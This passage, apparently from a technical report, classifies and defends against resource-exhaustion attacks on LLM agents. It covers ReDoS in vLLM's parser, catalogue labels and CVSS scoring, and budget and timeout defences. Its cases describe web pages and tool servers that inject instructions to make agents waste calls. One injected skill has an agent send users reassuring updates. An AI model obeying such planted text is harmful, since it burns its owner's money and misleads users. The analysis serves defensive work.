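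Regular expressions have a similar problem. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that even the engines in Go and Rust can be slow to prepare an expression that contains counters, such as one that allows up to 1,000 repetitions. A simple compiler copies the repeated part once for each possible repetition. If one such counter contains another, the compiler makes a million copies (1,000 × 1,000) from an expression of a few dozen characters. The guarantee that matching time grows linearly with the length of the text doesn't help, because it applies only after the engine has built these copies.

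Some matching methods use counters instead of making all the copies. If such a method covers the customer's grammar and allows exactly the same replies, the slow compilation is a flaw. Some slow compilers also list every combination of partial matches in advance. For text of a's and b's, a table that checks whether the 20th letter from the end is an a needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, while a program that tracks the partial matches as it reads needs only 21.

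That comparison must include the computation needed both to compile the grammar and to use it. A large table may take a long time to build but then speed up millions of replies. If no method needs much less computation overall, a slow grammar is just a request that takes a lot of work to process. This analysis rests on an analogy with regular expressions, and measurements of actual grammar compilers could change the conclusion.

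A customer who controls the grammar also has more ways to find a bad case than one who controls only the text. A June 2024 vulnerability record, listed in Common Weakness Enumeration's *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption*, describes how attackers could make Lunary, a tool for developers of language-model applications, unresponsive by manipulating the regular expressions themselves. When users can supply expressions as well as text, the developer has to consider the worst case for both.

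### An injected page and a weak parser

The causes can also occur in sequence. Suppose an attacker plants a web page with instructions for an agent to pass a certain string to a parser, and the parser hangs. The string causes the hang because the software uses a backtracking engine with a vulnerable regular expression, but the attacker delivered the string through the agent.

If the agent makes k calls to the parser and each takes t seconds, the total parser time is k·t. The page influences k, while the flaw can make t very large. In vLLM's old tool-call parser, one call with a 102-character string took 319 seconds, so if the harness tried that string ten times, the parser would run for 53 minutes. A hundred calls as fast as the one with a 38-character string would take a tenth of a second in total.

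The parser has an algorithmic-complexity flaw because a better parser could do the same job quickly. The agent's weakness is that it followed instructions from an untrusted page. Replacing the parser would end the hang, but the page could still send the agent on a long series of pointless steps. Blocking the page would end the hang only until someone found another way to deliver the string.

An investigator should therefore record both ReDoS and prompt injection as causes, so that developers repair the parser and also protect the agent against other planted instructions.

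### Finding the component responsible

An investigation can start with a timeline of when each model call, parser and tool began and finished, and how many tokens were used. If time and tokens rise together, the agent has probably done more model work. If time rises while tokens stay normal, the cause is more likely a tool, a queue or other software.

For example, the string that hung vLLM's parser was 102 characters long. At one token per character and the 74 tokens per second that *TraceLab* estimated for Codex, a model would write it in about 1.4 seconds. If the request takes over five minutes, writing the string accounts for almost none of the delay.

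Processor time helps distinguish computation from waiting. A tool that waits for a slow web page uses little processor time, while a backtracking parser keeps one processor busy. A profiler, which measures how much time a program spends in each function, can then help locate the slow code. It should cover library functions, since the copying in expandvars would be easy to miss in a profile of only the application's own code.

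### Varying the input length

The next step is to run the suspected component by itself, double the input size repeatedly, and check whether the running time doubles (linear growth), quadruples (quadratic) or increases by a larger factor with each doubling (exponential).

The larger inputs must keep the pattern that caused the delay. Crosby and Wallach would never have found the problem with Perl's hash tables by trying random keys, however many they used. For a slow regular expression, an investigator can lengthen the repeated part of the string but keep the ending, because the ending often makes the match fail.

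Start-up time can hide the growth at small sizes. In this made-up example, the component takes half a second for the smallest input, and the last column adds two seconds to start the program:

| Relative input size | Linear | Quadratic | Quadratic with start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| 4 | 2 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| 8 | 4 s | 32 s | 34 s |

When the measured time includes start-up, the first doubling multiplies it by only 1.6, which looks better than linear. The next two doublings multiply it by 2.5 and 3.4, and further doublings would bring the factor closer to 4.

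An investigator can estimate the rate of growth from two measurements with the formula

p = log(t₂/t₁)/log(n₂/n₁),

where t₁ and t₂ are the times for inputs of size n₁ and n₂. A result near 1 suggests linear growth, and one near 2 suggests quadratic growth. For vLLM's placeholder code, the times of 2.7 seconds at size 3,200 and 11.9 seconds at size 6,400 give p ≈ 2.1. For its tool-call parser, p is about 9 between 38 and 54 characters and about 19 between 86 and 102. A value that keeps rising like this suggests exponential growth.

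Testing agents takes more runs because their resource use varies even without an attack. A single pair of runs could make linear growth look quadratic, or hide the growth altogether.

### Replacing the component

Measuring how resource use grows with input size can reveal a possible flaw, but only comparison with another implementation can establish that the resource use is avoidable. The investigator runs both implementations on the same input and checks that the outputs match. The check should also cover many ordinary and unusual inputs, since the other implementation may be faster only because it handles some of them incorrectly.

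Crosby and Wallach made such a comparison when they tested colliding keys in two versions of Perl. Each version quickly stored the keys that overwhelmed the other, so the long delay was avoidable. But each version had its own set of bad keys, so switching versions would only have changed which keys were dangerous. A replacement that is fast on one attack input can still have a bad worst case on other inputs.

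In a larger comparison, Bhuiyan and colleagues tested 1,000 regular expressions, half predicted by their tools to be exponential and half polynomial. They ran the same attack strings on old and new versions of several engines, with optional defences turned on. Exponential behaviour disappeared in C# and JavaScript but persisted in Ruby and Java. Polynomial behaviour persisted in JavaScript and Java. The comparison covered only the expressions that each engine supported, which is needed for fairness because an engine that rejects an expression hasn't done the same work.

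An investigator can test the software that serves a model by running the same model in another serving program, with settings that make the model's choice of tokens as repeatable as possible. If the replies match but one program takes hundreds of times as long on the same hardware, that program is at fault. Changing the model is less informative, because a different model may write a shorter answer or ignore the planted text. That would show that the behaviour isn't inevitable, but it wouldn't reveal wasted computation in the server.

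If an investigator finds no replacement that is much faster, the component is probably performing a designed function. This conclusion is less certain than a finding that it has a flaw. A single fast, equivalent implementation proves that the slowness is avoidable, but a failed search may only mean that the investigator missed one.

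## How security catalogues classify the two causes

When an investigator traces an outage or a large bill to a component, the label for the finding depends on the catalogue as well as the cause, because catalogues sort by different things. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists mistakes in products, such as a missing limit or a slow algorithm. MITRE, which runs CWE, also runs ATLAS, a list of what attackers do to AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for application security, lists the main risks to applications built on language models. The Top Level Cyber Threat Clusters (TLCTC), a much smaller project, sort attacks by the cause they exploit.

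Resource exhaustion is hard to classify in any of the security catalogues because the phrase can mean a mistake, an attack or a result. MITRE's *CWE-400*, the general entry on the subject, notes that the meaning depends on perspective.

### Five CWE entries

CWE arranges mistakes in a tree. The most abstract ones, called pillars, are at the top, with classes, bases and variants below them. A base is specific enough to suggest ways of finding and preventing the mistake, so MITRE prefers bases for labelling the root cause of a published vulnerability, which it calls mapping. These five entries matter most here:

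| Entry | Mistake | Level | Parent | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-400 | Uncontrolled resource consumption | Class | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime | Discouraged |
| CWE-405 | Asymmetric resource consumption | Class | CWE-400 | Allowed with review |
| CWE-407 | Inefficient algorithmic complexity | Class | CWE-405 | Allowed with review |
| CWE-1333 | Inefficient regular expression | Base | CWE-407 | Allowed |
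| CWE-770 | Allocation without limits or throttling | Base | CWE-400 and CWE-665, improper initialisation | Allowed |

Algorithmic-complexity flaws belong under MITRE's *CWE-407*, which covers algorithms with an inefficient worst case that an attacker can trigger. The word "inefficient" implies that a better method exists. The entry gives no way to check this, but comparing the algorithm with another implementation helps.

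A September 2026 record in the Common Weakness Enumeration list for CWE-407 fits the definition well. It describes an extension of commonmark, a library that converts formatted text to web pages. The extension took quadratic time to scan a list of neighbouring elements, so about 32 KB of repeated attribute blocks took more than five seconds to process.

MITRE classifies a missing limit under *CWE-770*. In one of its examples, an event website offered each customer up to ten tickets, but the server never enforced the maximum. The fault is the missing check rather than an algorithm, so a faster server would not fix it. MITRE also lists CWE-770 under business logic errors.

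CWE-770 covers "reusable" resources, which become available again after use, such as memory, connections and space in a KV cache. Money isn't reusable in this sense, so the entry fits an agent that exhausts a server's resources better than one that only runs up a bill.

MITRE's *CWE-405* applies when an attacker can make a product do far more work than the attacker does. Either cause can create this imbalance. CWE lists algorithmic-complexity flaws and zip bombs (CWE-409) as separate children of this entry, and the test for a flaw also separates them.

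The entry also gives an example of a function that works as designed. A client can ask a server to use only the most computationally intensive encryption methods the server supports, while doing almost no work to prepare its own messages. MITRE suggests disabling those methods but notes that the business may need them.

CWE also has a simplified tree for labelling published vulnerabilities. It keeps CWE-770 (missing limits) under CWE-400 (uncontrolled consumption), but puts CWE-407 (slow algorithms) on a separate branch with CWE-1333 below it. Someone using the simplified tree therefore has to choose between a missing limit and a slow algorithm near the top, while the full tree puts both under uncontrolled consumption.

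MITRE's *CWE-1333* is unclear about which inefficient regular expressions count as weaknesses. Its description covers any expression whose worst case is inefficient "and possibly exponential", which would include quadratic ones. But under a note further down, backtracking is a weakness only if the number of attempts grows exponentially, the text can fail to match, and the text can be long enough. The textbook expression (a+)+$ meets all three conditions. The repaired expression in vLLM's tool-call parser still takes quadratic time, so it would fit the description but not meet the note's conditions.

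MITRE is also inconsistent about how likely attackers are to exploit each weakness. It rates the likelihood as low for CWE-407 but high for CWE-1333, which is a type of CWE-407. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public account of a real ReDoS attack, so the high rating deserves some scepticism.

### Why so many records use the general label

MITRE discourages mapping vulnerabilities to CWE-400 because people often use it to describe a vulnerability's impact. Almost any denial of service uses up some resource, so the label is little help in working out what to fix. MITRE recommends looking for the specific mistake and suggests several alternatives to CWE-400.

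Those alternatives would separate the flaws that AgentDoS found. CWE-772 covers resources that a program fails to release when it no longer needs them, so it fits the agents that never delete downloaded files. CWE-770 fits the agent that loads any number of pages into memory at once.

The advice has had limited success. GCVE's *CWE-400* lists about 6,200 vulnerability records, more than the other four entries combined. GCVE's *CWE-770* has 4,222, the Common Weakness Enumeration list for CWE-1333 has 916, GCVE's *CWE-407* has 193 and GCVE's *CWE-405* has 125. One record can have several labels, so these counts don't give the number of distinct flaws. Many records also predate MITRE's current advice.

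Some records labelled CWE-400 contain too little information for a better label. The record for a program called goproxy lists only a denial of service through "unspecified vectors". Other records describe the mistake quite precisely. In one, the message broker Apache Qpid failed to enforce a maximum size for incoming data frames, which sounds like a missing limit.

The general label CWE-400 could describe either of two flaws in Fulgur, a program that converts web pages to PDF. According to a record from September 2026, a few bytes of input specifying an empty box with an enormous height could make Fulgur produce about 10,000 blank pages. The program had a check that should have collapsed such boxes, but the check skipped certain kinds of element. Versions before 0.19.0 also had no limit on the number of pages, a problem that has its own advisory.

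A specific label can also be wrong. vLLM's list-copying flaw is labelled CWE-1333, but CWE-407 would be correct. The error may have occurred because MITRE asks people to look for a more specific entry below CWE-407, and CWE-1333 is the only one. MITRE also warns against forcing a vulnerability into a lower-level entry just because such entries are preferred.

CWE 5.0 may make the choice easier. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), this version was released on 28 October 2026 and can describe each weakness by separate "dimensions", such as the behaviour and the resource involved. GCVE's *CWE-770* lists the behaviour as allocation and its property as "without limits or throttling". A search by behaviour could then find missing limits regardless of which resource ran out, if the people who file vulnerabilities choose the right entry.

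### Prompt injection in CWE

CWE only recently began to group weaknesses by their relevance to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, added in April 2026, lists 17 that are unique to AI products or common in them. None of the five resource entries is on the list, although MITRE describes CWE-400 as often prevalent in AI products. A developer who checks only this list would therefore overlook both missing limits and slow parsers.

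The CWE list includes prompt injection as CWE-1427, the mistake of building prompts from outside data so that the model can't tell the developer's instructions from other text. GCVE's *CWE 1427* places it under command injection (CWE-77) and warns that any outside source that may contain untrusted data could be malicious. The category therefore covers a planted web page and arguably text from a hostile tool server, but it wouldn't cover a very long document that contains no instructions.

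MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* advises asking whether a weakness is unique to AI or a general one that happens to occur in AI software. The regular expression weakness in vLLM is general, even though the parser was used only to read a language model's output. MITRE admits that, as of version 4.20, attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them, and that much of the latest research concerns attacks.

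### Attack techniques in ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS describes an attacker's actions and aims, so an entry doesn't depend on whether the victim's software has a flaw. Two of its techniques involve exhausting resources. In one, *Denial of AI Service*, an attacker tries to slow or shut down a service by flooding it with requests or sending inputs that require a lot of useless computation. A slow parser and a decoy problem could both cause that computation, and the entry doesn't distinguish between them.

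The other technique, described in MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*, aims to increase the victim's costs. It has three sub-techniques:

- Excessive Queries, which uses many simple requests.
- Resource-Intensive Queries, which uses a few demanding ones.
- Agentic Resource Consumption, which uses text in the model's context to make an agent waste resources.

The techniques differ in the attacker's purpose, but their effects overlap. MITRE's description of Cost Harvesting includes full queues and unresponsive services, as well as autoscaling, in which a cloud service automatically rents more machines when demand rises. The same flood of requests might therefore take down a fixed set of machines but only raise the bill for a service that scales. An investigator who sees the result may not be able to tell whether the attacker wanted an outage or a higher bill.

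MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* is the closest match in these catalogues to attacks that multiply an agent's steps. The attacker uses prompt injection or poisoned data from a tool to cause unnecessary searches or tool calls. The entry also covers an agent that keeps delegating tasks to itself, and one that an attacker persuades to write a program with an infinite loop. It groups these cases by how the attacker influences the agent, so a long but working procedure gets the same label as a loop that crashes the program.

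MITRE distinguishes Cost Harvesting from resource hijacking, in which the attacker wants to use the computing power. Using a stolen key for real work is therefore hijacking, and LeechHijack is also closer to hijacking.

### Application risks in OWASP's lists

OWASP publishes a list of ten major risks for applications that use language models. In the 2023–24 edition, *LLM04* was called Model Denial of Service and covered high costs as well as poor service. In one of its scenarios, which resembles later laboratory attacks on agents, a tool reads a web page to answer a harmless question, and text on the page makes the tool request many more pages.

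The entry had a broad and rather uneven set of examples. Several involved inputs that reached or exceeded the context window. Another was an incident at the software company Sourcegraph, where an attacker used a leaked administrator token to change request rate limits.

OWASP replaced this entry with Unbounded Consumption in its 2025 edition. The new name refers to the missing limit instead of the resulting outage, so it fits an agent that stays available and answers correctly while its owner's bill grows. The new entry is also broader, and includes copying a model by sending it many queries, which the earlier edition covered under a separate risk, model theft. Copying a model may take a lot of computation, but the attacker wants the model, so an attack classified under the new entry isn't necessarily an attempt to exhaust a resource.

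OWASP also released a list for agentic applications in December 2025, but none of its ten entries is specifically about resource use. An attack in which a web page or tool server prolongs an agent's task fits best under Tool Misuse and Exploitation, because the agent's own tools do the unnecessary work.

These lists are meant to help developers set priorities, not to identify the line of code responsible. A slow tool-call parser has no obvious place in the main list. It could come under Unbounded Consumption because of its effect, or under Improper Output Handling because it reads the model's output. The latter, called Insecure Output Handling in the earlier edition, covers insufficient checks on what a model writes.

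### Sorting attacks by cause in TLCTC

TLCTC comes closest to separating designed functions from flaws. Its Abuse of Functions cluster (#1) covers attacks that misuse something the system is meant to do. Exploiting Server (#2) covers attacks on flaws in software that is answering a request, and Exploiting Client (#3) covers attacks on flaws in software that is handling a response. Flooding Attack (#6) covers attacks that overwhelm a system's capacity.

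Under this scheme, a slow regular expression in a server belongs in #2 even if the only visible effect is a busy processor. A rush of valid requests belongs in #6 because each request takes a normal amount of work. Both classifications agree with the test for a flaw.

Attacks that trigger a lot of work with few messages are harder to classify. A hostile tool server may send an agent only a handful of replies, which hardly resembles a flood, yet the resulting model calls can use up a shared server's capacity. It seems most sensible to classify the agent's following of the hostile server's instructions under #1 and the exhausted capacity under #6. If the victim gets a large bill but no resource runs out, only #1 applies.

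This reading is an inference from the clusters' intended scope, and other users of the scheme might decide differently. Few organisations seem to have adopted TLCTC. Its creators used AI to help map its clusters to CWE entries, and they mark the mapping as experimental, so it isn't strong evidence about how to classify a particular weakness.

### Three incidents in four catalogues

The table shows how each catalogue would classify three incidents: a tool server that prolongs a task, a ReDoS flaw in a tool-call parser, and a planted page that makes an agent trigger that flaw. The classifications are the best matches to the published entries, and none of the catalogues has officially classified these cases.

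| Incident | CWE | ATLAS | OWASP (2025) | TLCTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server prolongs a task | CWE-834 (excessive iteration) or CWE-770, plus CWE-1427 | Agentic Resource Consumption | Unbounded Consumption | #1, plus #6 if capacity runs out |
| ReDoS in a tool-call parser | CWE-1333 | Denial of AI Service | Improper Output Handling or Unbounded Consumption | #2, or #3 if the parser runs in a client |
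| Injected page triggers the parser | CWE-1427 and CWE-1333 | LLM Prompt Injection and Denial of AI Service | Prompt Injection, plus the parser's label | #1, then #2 or #3 |

The tool server is easy to classify in ATLAS because the attacker's actions are clear. It is difficult to classify in CWE, which requires a mistake in a product, because the server works as its owner intends. The mistake must therefore be in the agent, which lets a tool call continue for too many rounds and treats outside text as instructions. CWE-834 describes the repeated rounds, and CWE-770 fits better if they tie up memory or connections.

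Even these labels depend on what the developer intended. MITRE reserves CWE-400 for products that are expected to track and restrict their use of resources, and CWE-770 refers to "intended restrictions". Someone who deliberately runs a research agent without a step limit may not regard the missing limit as a weakness. Two identical agents doing the same amount of work can therefore get different CWE labels. The test for a flaw avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the same work could take fewer resources.

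CWE-1333 is the most useful label for the ReDoS flaw because it identifies the kind of code the developer needs to repair. The ATLAS label, Denial of AI Service, describes the attack accurately but would apply equally to a prompt that produces a very long answer. Someone who saw only the ATLAS label might cap the length of replies, which would not stop a short string from hanging the parser.

TLCTC identifies the right general cause, but its label depends on where the parser runs. In vLLM, the parser runs on the server that answers a user's request, which suggests #2. An agent could run the same parser on its own machine to process a model provider's reply, which would suggest #3. The fix is the same in both cases, although different people may have to install it.

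For the injected page, the catalogues' classifications differ mainly if an analyst has to choose one label instead of recording both causes. CWE lets analysts link the two as a chain, in which one weakness makes another reachable. Separate records may still be more practical, because the agent and the parser often come from different developers.

### How CVSS scores a large bill

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easy the attack is and how badly it exposes secret data (confidentiality), alters data (integrity) or disrupts service (availability). It does not measure financial loss.

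In version 3.1, if the effects stay within the vulnerable component, the impact is

6.42·[1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A stand for the three kinds of harm. Each is 0 for no harm, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The score is the impact plus a number for ease of attack, rounded up to one decimal place. That number is about 3.89 for a simple attack over a network that needs no account and no help from a user. If the impact is zero, the whole score is zero.

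Most resource-exhaustion attacks harm only availability, so C and I are zero and the impact is 6.42·A:

| Effect of the attack | Availability harm | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service stops | High | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Service is slower or partly unavailable | Low | 1.41 | 5.3 |
| Service is normal, but the bill rises | None | 0 | 0 |

Published records follow this pattern. Apache Qpid could run out of memory and shut down, and GCVE's record lists high harm to availability and a severity of "high". A flood against the remote-login service of a Cisco wireless product blocked that service but nothing else, and the record lists low harm to availability and a severity of "moderate".

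An attack that only increases the victim's bill gets a CVSS score of zero, however large the bill is. In the earlier laptop example, a thousand visits to the planted page would cost the victims $7,360, but the score would still be zero if every agent answered on time.

A spending limit can raise the severity score. If an agent has a budget of $100 a day and each attacked task costs $7.72, the thirteenth attacked task would exceed the budget, and the agent would stop serving everyone until the next day. An analyst could count this as high harm to availability and score it 7.5. The agent would then be rated severely vulnerable even though its owner had limited the loss to $100, while an agent with no limit and a much larger bill would not be rated vulnerable at all.

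Analysts might avoid a score of zero by arguing that the attack makes the service slightly slower, or that planted text has altered the agent's actions and so caused low harm to integrity. Either argument gives a score of 5.3, because the formula treats the three kinds of harm alike. But that score would measure a side effect, and would be the same for a bill of $10 and a bill of $10,000.

The score for a slow parser also doesn't depend on how slow it is. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, a score of 7.5 falls to 6.5, which counts as medium. This is consistent with both vLLM flaws being rated medium even though their growth rates differ. An attacker who instead plants a page and has to wait for a user to send an agent there needs no account, but the user's involvement lowers the score by the same amount.

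The score can also depend on how an application uses a library. The Fulgur advisory bases its rating on a reasonable worst case, in which a public service accepts web pages from strangers, and states that a particular application may justify a lower rating. An agent's developer could similarly lower the rating for a parser that reads only trusted files.

CVSS 4.0 separates harm to the vulnerable system from harm to other systems. This could help describe an agent that overloads a shared model server, but there is still no metric for financial loss. Version 2 had an optional metric, Collateral Damage Potential, that could include lost revenue, but version 3 removed it. An organisation that fixes vulnerabilities in order of CVSS score will therefore leave cost attacks until last unless it records the expected bill separately.

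## Which defences work against which cause

A developer can fix an algorithmic-complexity flaw with a better algorithm or a safer engine, but no such fix exists when an attacker abuses a function that works as designed. To defend against this abuse, the agent's owner has to decide in advance how much work to allow and who may request it, and any limit will sometimes stop an honest user.

### Input limits for complexity flaws

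An owner who can't wait for a repair can limit the length of the input. This works well against quadratic flaws, because a tenth of the input takes a hundredth of the time. In the shell-quote test, 63 KB of words froze a server for 4.5 seconds, so 6.3 KB would freeze it for about 45 milliseconds.

Limiting input length works badly against exponential flaws. vLLM's old tool-call parser took half a second on 70 characters and more than five minutes on 102, so a safe limit would have rejected many genuine tool calls.

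### What a timeout contains

A timeout stops any job that runs past a set limit, so it helps even before anyone has found the flaw. It suits parsers because they normally finish in milliseconds but may run for minutes under attack, so almost any limit in between separates normal jobs from attacks. Models have no such gap, since o3 took more than six minutes on an average AIME 2024 problem without being attacked.

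A timeout doesn't remove the flaw, but it forces an attacker to send more requests. With a timeout of t seconds, keeping k processor cores busy takes k/t requests per second. On an eight-core machine with no timeout, a string that hangs the parser for 319 seconds only has to arrive once every 40 seconds to keep every core busy. A one-second timeout raises that to eight times a second, which a rate limit is much more likely to catch.

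The timeout also has to be able to fire while the parser is stuck. In Node.js, a timer in the same thread can't fire until the parser finishes, so the parser should run in a separate process that the server can kill. Killing it should also free any resources the request was holding, such as its share of the KV cache. If the harness then retries the same string, the parser will get stuck again.

Token limits barely help against this kind of flaw, because a very short string can trigger it.

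### Budgets at four levels

A budget is an enforced limit on the tokens, steps, time, memory or money that a call, task, user or the whole service can use. Zhou and colleagues capped each call at 16,384 output tokens when they tested their malicious tool server. The table shows how much output an attacker could still obtain under that cap, with further limits on the number of calls, tasks and users. Costs are calculated at GPT-6 Astra's output price.

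| Limits in force | Output still possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 tokens per call | 16,384 per call | $0.82 |
| Also 50 calls per task | 819,200 per task | $40.96 |
| Also 20 tasks per user per day | 16.4 million per user per day | $819 |
| Also 1,000 users | 16.4 billion per day | $819,200 |

A limit on each call can't cap the cost of a whole task, because nothing tracks the total across calls. A $2 budget for the task would cap it, however the agent divided the spending between calls.

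Most agent frameworks limit the number of steps an agent can take. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists LangChain's limit on iterations, the OpenAI Agents SDK's limit on turns, and similar settings in AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI. These limits stop an endless loop, but they control spending only loosely, because a single step may cost from a fraction of a cent to several dollars.

Setting a task budget is difficult because legitimate tasks vary widely in cost. In *TraceLab*, the median session cost $0.61 and one in a hundred cost $178 or more. A limit of $0.61 would interrupt half of those sessions. A limit of $178 would interrupt only about one percent of them, but it would let an attacker make a median session about 290 times as expensive.

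Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, suggest dividing responsibility among four parties. The provider sets an outer limit for the account, the company allocates budgets to applications and workflows, the developer defines what counts as progress, and the user may set a lower limit for a task. The tightest limit applies, and no party can raise a limit set by a party above it.

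### Checking the budget before the call

A harness that adds up the cost after each call detects an overrun only after the money is spent. It is safer to estimate the most a call could cost, reserve that amount from the budget, make the call, and return what is left over.

Parallel agents make this harder. Suppose a task has 10 cents left and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment. Each finds 10 cents and starts a call that costs 8, so the task overspends by 6 cents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this failure with ordinary Python code, which exceeded the shared budget in all 30 runs. A version that locked the balance during each check never did. Khan's own solution is a library for the programming language Rust. Before a program can run, the library rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice. It matched the locked Python version, staying within budget every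 time.

Khan collected 63 reports of budget overruns from public issue trackers, covering 21 agent frameworks and related projects. These are reports of failures, not attacks, and Khan doesn't claim they show how common overruns are. But they suggest that many owners need a working budget whether or not anyone is attacking them.

Setting money aside based on a cautious estimate ties up far more than the call will use. Khan's default method reserved 4 to 6 times the actual cost. An estimate based on the provider's token count came close to the actual cost but added about 1 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

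The reserve for a single call can exceed a small budget. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the harness must reserve 82 cents for the output of a call that may write 16,384 tokens, although a typical reply of 214 tokens costs about one cent. A task with a 10-cent budget could never start unless the harness also lowered the cap on each reply.

Khan makes no guarantee for reasoning models, saying that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output cap doesn't limit. This problem arises only on services whose cap excludes reasoning tokens.

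### When the budget runs out

The simplest response is to stop the agent. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent reaches the maximum number of turns, and the application has to decide what to do next. Stopping limits the loss but can leave a task half-finished. For example, an agent booking a trip might have paid for the outbound flight but not yet booked the return.

The agent could also return what it has done so far, but the harness must then reserve enough money for one last call, and late calls are expensive. In the earlier worked example, the hundredth call reads 104,000 tokens, so using it to write a 1,000-token summary would cost about 17 cents, even with caching.

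Asking the user works only if someone is there to answer, so it doesn't work for a task that runs overnight. The harness should write the question and include the amount spent and the number of steps. If the model writes the question, planted text can influence the explanation. The *Clawdrain* skill already told the agent to send reassuring updates.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a way to extend the budget automatically. Their harness starts each task with 10 cents and raises the limit to 13 and then 16 cents when it has confirmed that the agent reached set milestones. Claims of progress from the model or a tool don't count. With Mistral Small 4, the agent succeeded in 22 of 24 long tasks. With a fixed limit of 10 cents, it succeeded in 13, and the limit interrupted 9.

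The comparison gives the extendable budget an advantage, because it allowed up to 60 percent more spending. A fixed limit of 16 cents might have done as well on these tasks. The reason for tying money to progress is that an attacker who only wastes time shouldn't get the extra 6 cents, but the experiment didn't test this because none of its tasks involved an attacker.

### Limiting what a tool result can do

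Budgets limit the damage after untrusted content has reached the agent. An owner can also limit what that content can cause by installing fewer outside tools, restricting the size of results and capping how many sub-agents a task may start. Checking a result's format isn't enough because, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues point out, a valid result can still be padded or contain a request for another call.

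Since a result costs money each time the model rereads it, they also tested three ways of handling old results: keeping them in full, deleting them, or replacing them with short summaries that the harness wrote by fixed rules, without another model call. On tasks where old results only repeated known facts, keeping everything cost 21 to 36 percent more than the alternatives. On tasks that needed earlier results, the agent succeeded 2 times out of 12 on each of two providers when old results were deleted, and 10 and 11 times when they were summarised.

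Summarising results by fixed rules requires them to have a predictable structure, as an order record does. The rules would be much harder to write for an arbitrary web page, where nobody knows beforehand which sentence will matter.

### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls in a four-part defence for agents that do routine business tasks, such as customer service.

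Before the task starts, trusted software divides it into subtasks and fixes their sequence. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones. A subtask counts as finished only after the software checks the company's own records, for example to see whether an order has really changed. The agent then moves on with a short summary instead of the old conversation.

Each subtask gets one token budget, which retries and new plans can't renew. The software estimates the budget from honest training runs, and has to allow for reserves as well as use. Suppose a subtask makes three calls that use 5,000 tokens each, but each call needs a reserve of 20,000. The total use is only 15,000. By the third call, though, the agent has spent 10,000 and must set aside another 20,000, so it needs a budget of 30,000. The final budget is

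1.02 × max(estimated need, reserve for the first call).

The estimate is meant to cover about 95 percent of training tasks, and the paper's formula requires at least 19 such tasks. One of the five test areas had only three, and it is unclear how Chen and colleagues set the budgets for that area.

Every model and tool call passes through a gateway that reserves the tokens, makes the call, records what the call actually used and checks the result before releasing it. It also monitors for repeated calls, repeated errors and lack of progress.

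If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the software freezes it and rebuilds a clean context from facts it can verify. It may then try again, using a separate pool that holds 10 percent of the task's tokens. The software gets at most three such attempts per task, and nothing refills the pool.

Overall, the defence did little harm to honest users. The evaluation used 127 test tasks to compare the defended agent with one that had the same list of subtasks but no budgets or gateway. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents succeeded 76 percent of the time, and the defence raised token use by 0.2 percent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defence raised the success rate from 83 to 86 percent and reduced token use by 1.4 percent.

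Results in individual areas varied more. Telecom tasks used 9.1 percent more tokens with Qwen, while banking tasks used 20 percent fewer. Success on retail tasks fell by 5 percentage points with Qwen, but that is only about two of 39 tasks.

Chen and colleagues then tested three attacks. One adds 128 KiB of useless text to the conversation after a tool call, up to four times. Another puts up to 512 KiB of repetitive text, or roughly 130,000 tokens, in a single tool result. The third blocks up to four tool calls and returns a false timeout error with advice to retry. At the highest strength, the results with Qwen were:

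| Attack | Tokens per task, without → with defence | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated useless text | 274,700 → 212,800 | −14 points |
| One huge tool result | 912,800 → about 211,000 | −3 points |
| False timeouts | 218,300 → 207,200 | +5 points |

The defence is most useful against the huge result, because a budget can refuse the next call as soon as its reserve becomes too large. It could save few tokens against the false timeouts, because the four false errors added only 22 percent to the about 179,400 tokens the undefended agent used without any attack.

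The defence saved 22.5 percent of the tokens against repeated useless text but reduced the success rate from 57 to 43 percent. Over 100 tasks, that is about 6.2 million tokens saved and 14 more failures, so the undefended agent would have been the better choice if avoiding one failure was worth more than about 440,000 tokens to the company. With DeepSeek, the defence also lowered the success rate under both this attack and the false timeouts when they were at their highest strength.

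Much of the remaining success came from recovery. Averaged over all strengths, the defended agent completed 55 to 64 percent of attacked tasks with the recovery pool and 21 to 31 percent without it. A budget that simply stops the agent would therefore have limited resource use but still let the attacker block most tasks.

The method works only for tasks that the owner can divide in advance and check against reliable records. Refunds qualify, as do coding tasks with good tests, but open-ended research doesn't.

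### Keeping users apart

A provider can use budgets to protect its money, but it also has to stop one customer from slowing down the rest. A server that takes requests in order of arrival favours whoever sends the most. Giving each user one turn in rotation (round robin) removes that advantage but ignores how long each turn takes. If one of ten users sends requests that take 12 times as long as everyone else's, that user gets 12/(12 + 9), or 57 percent, of the server's time.

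*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pluggable and Dynamic DoS-Defense Framework, which tries to correct for length. It keeps a queue and a reputation score for each user. After each request, it compares the running time, GPU use, memory, input length and output length with those of past honest requests. It combines these into one measure of how much the request used and another of how closely its pattern resembles normal use. Using both measures is meant to spare honest users who send long documents. A user's score rises if both look normal, falls slightly if only one looks abnormal, and falls sharply if both do. The server serves the users with the highest scores first.

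The score also sets a soft limit on the length of a reply,

L = L_min + (S/S₀)·(L_max − L_min),

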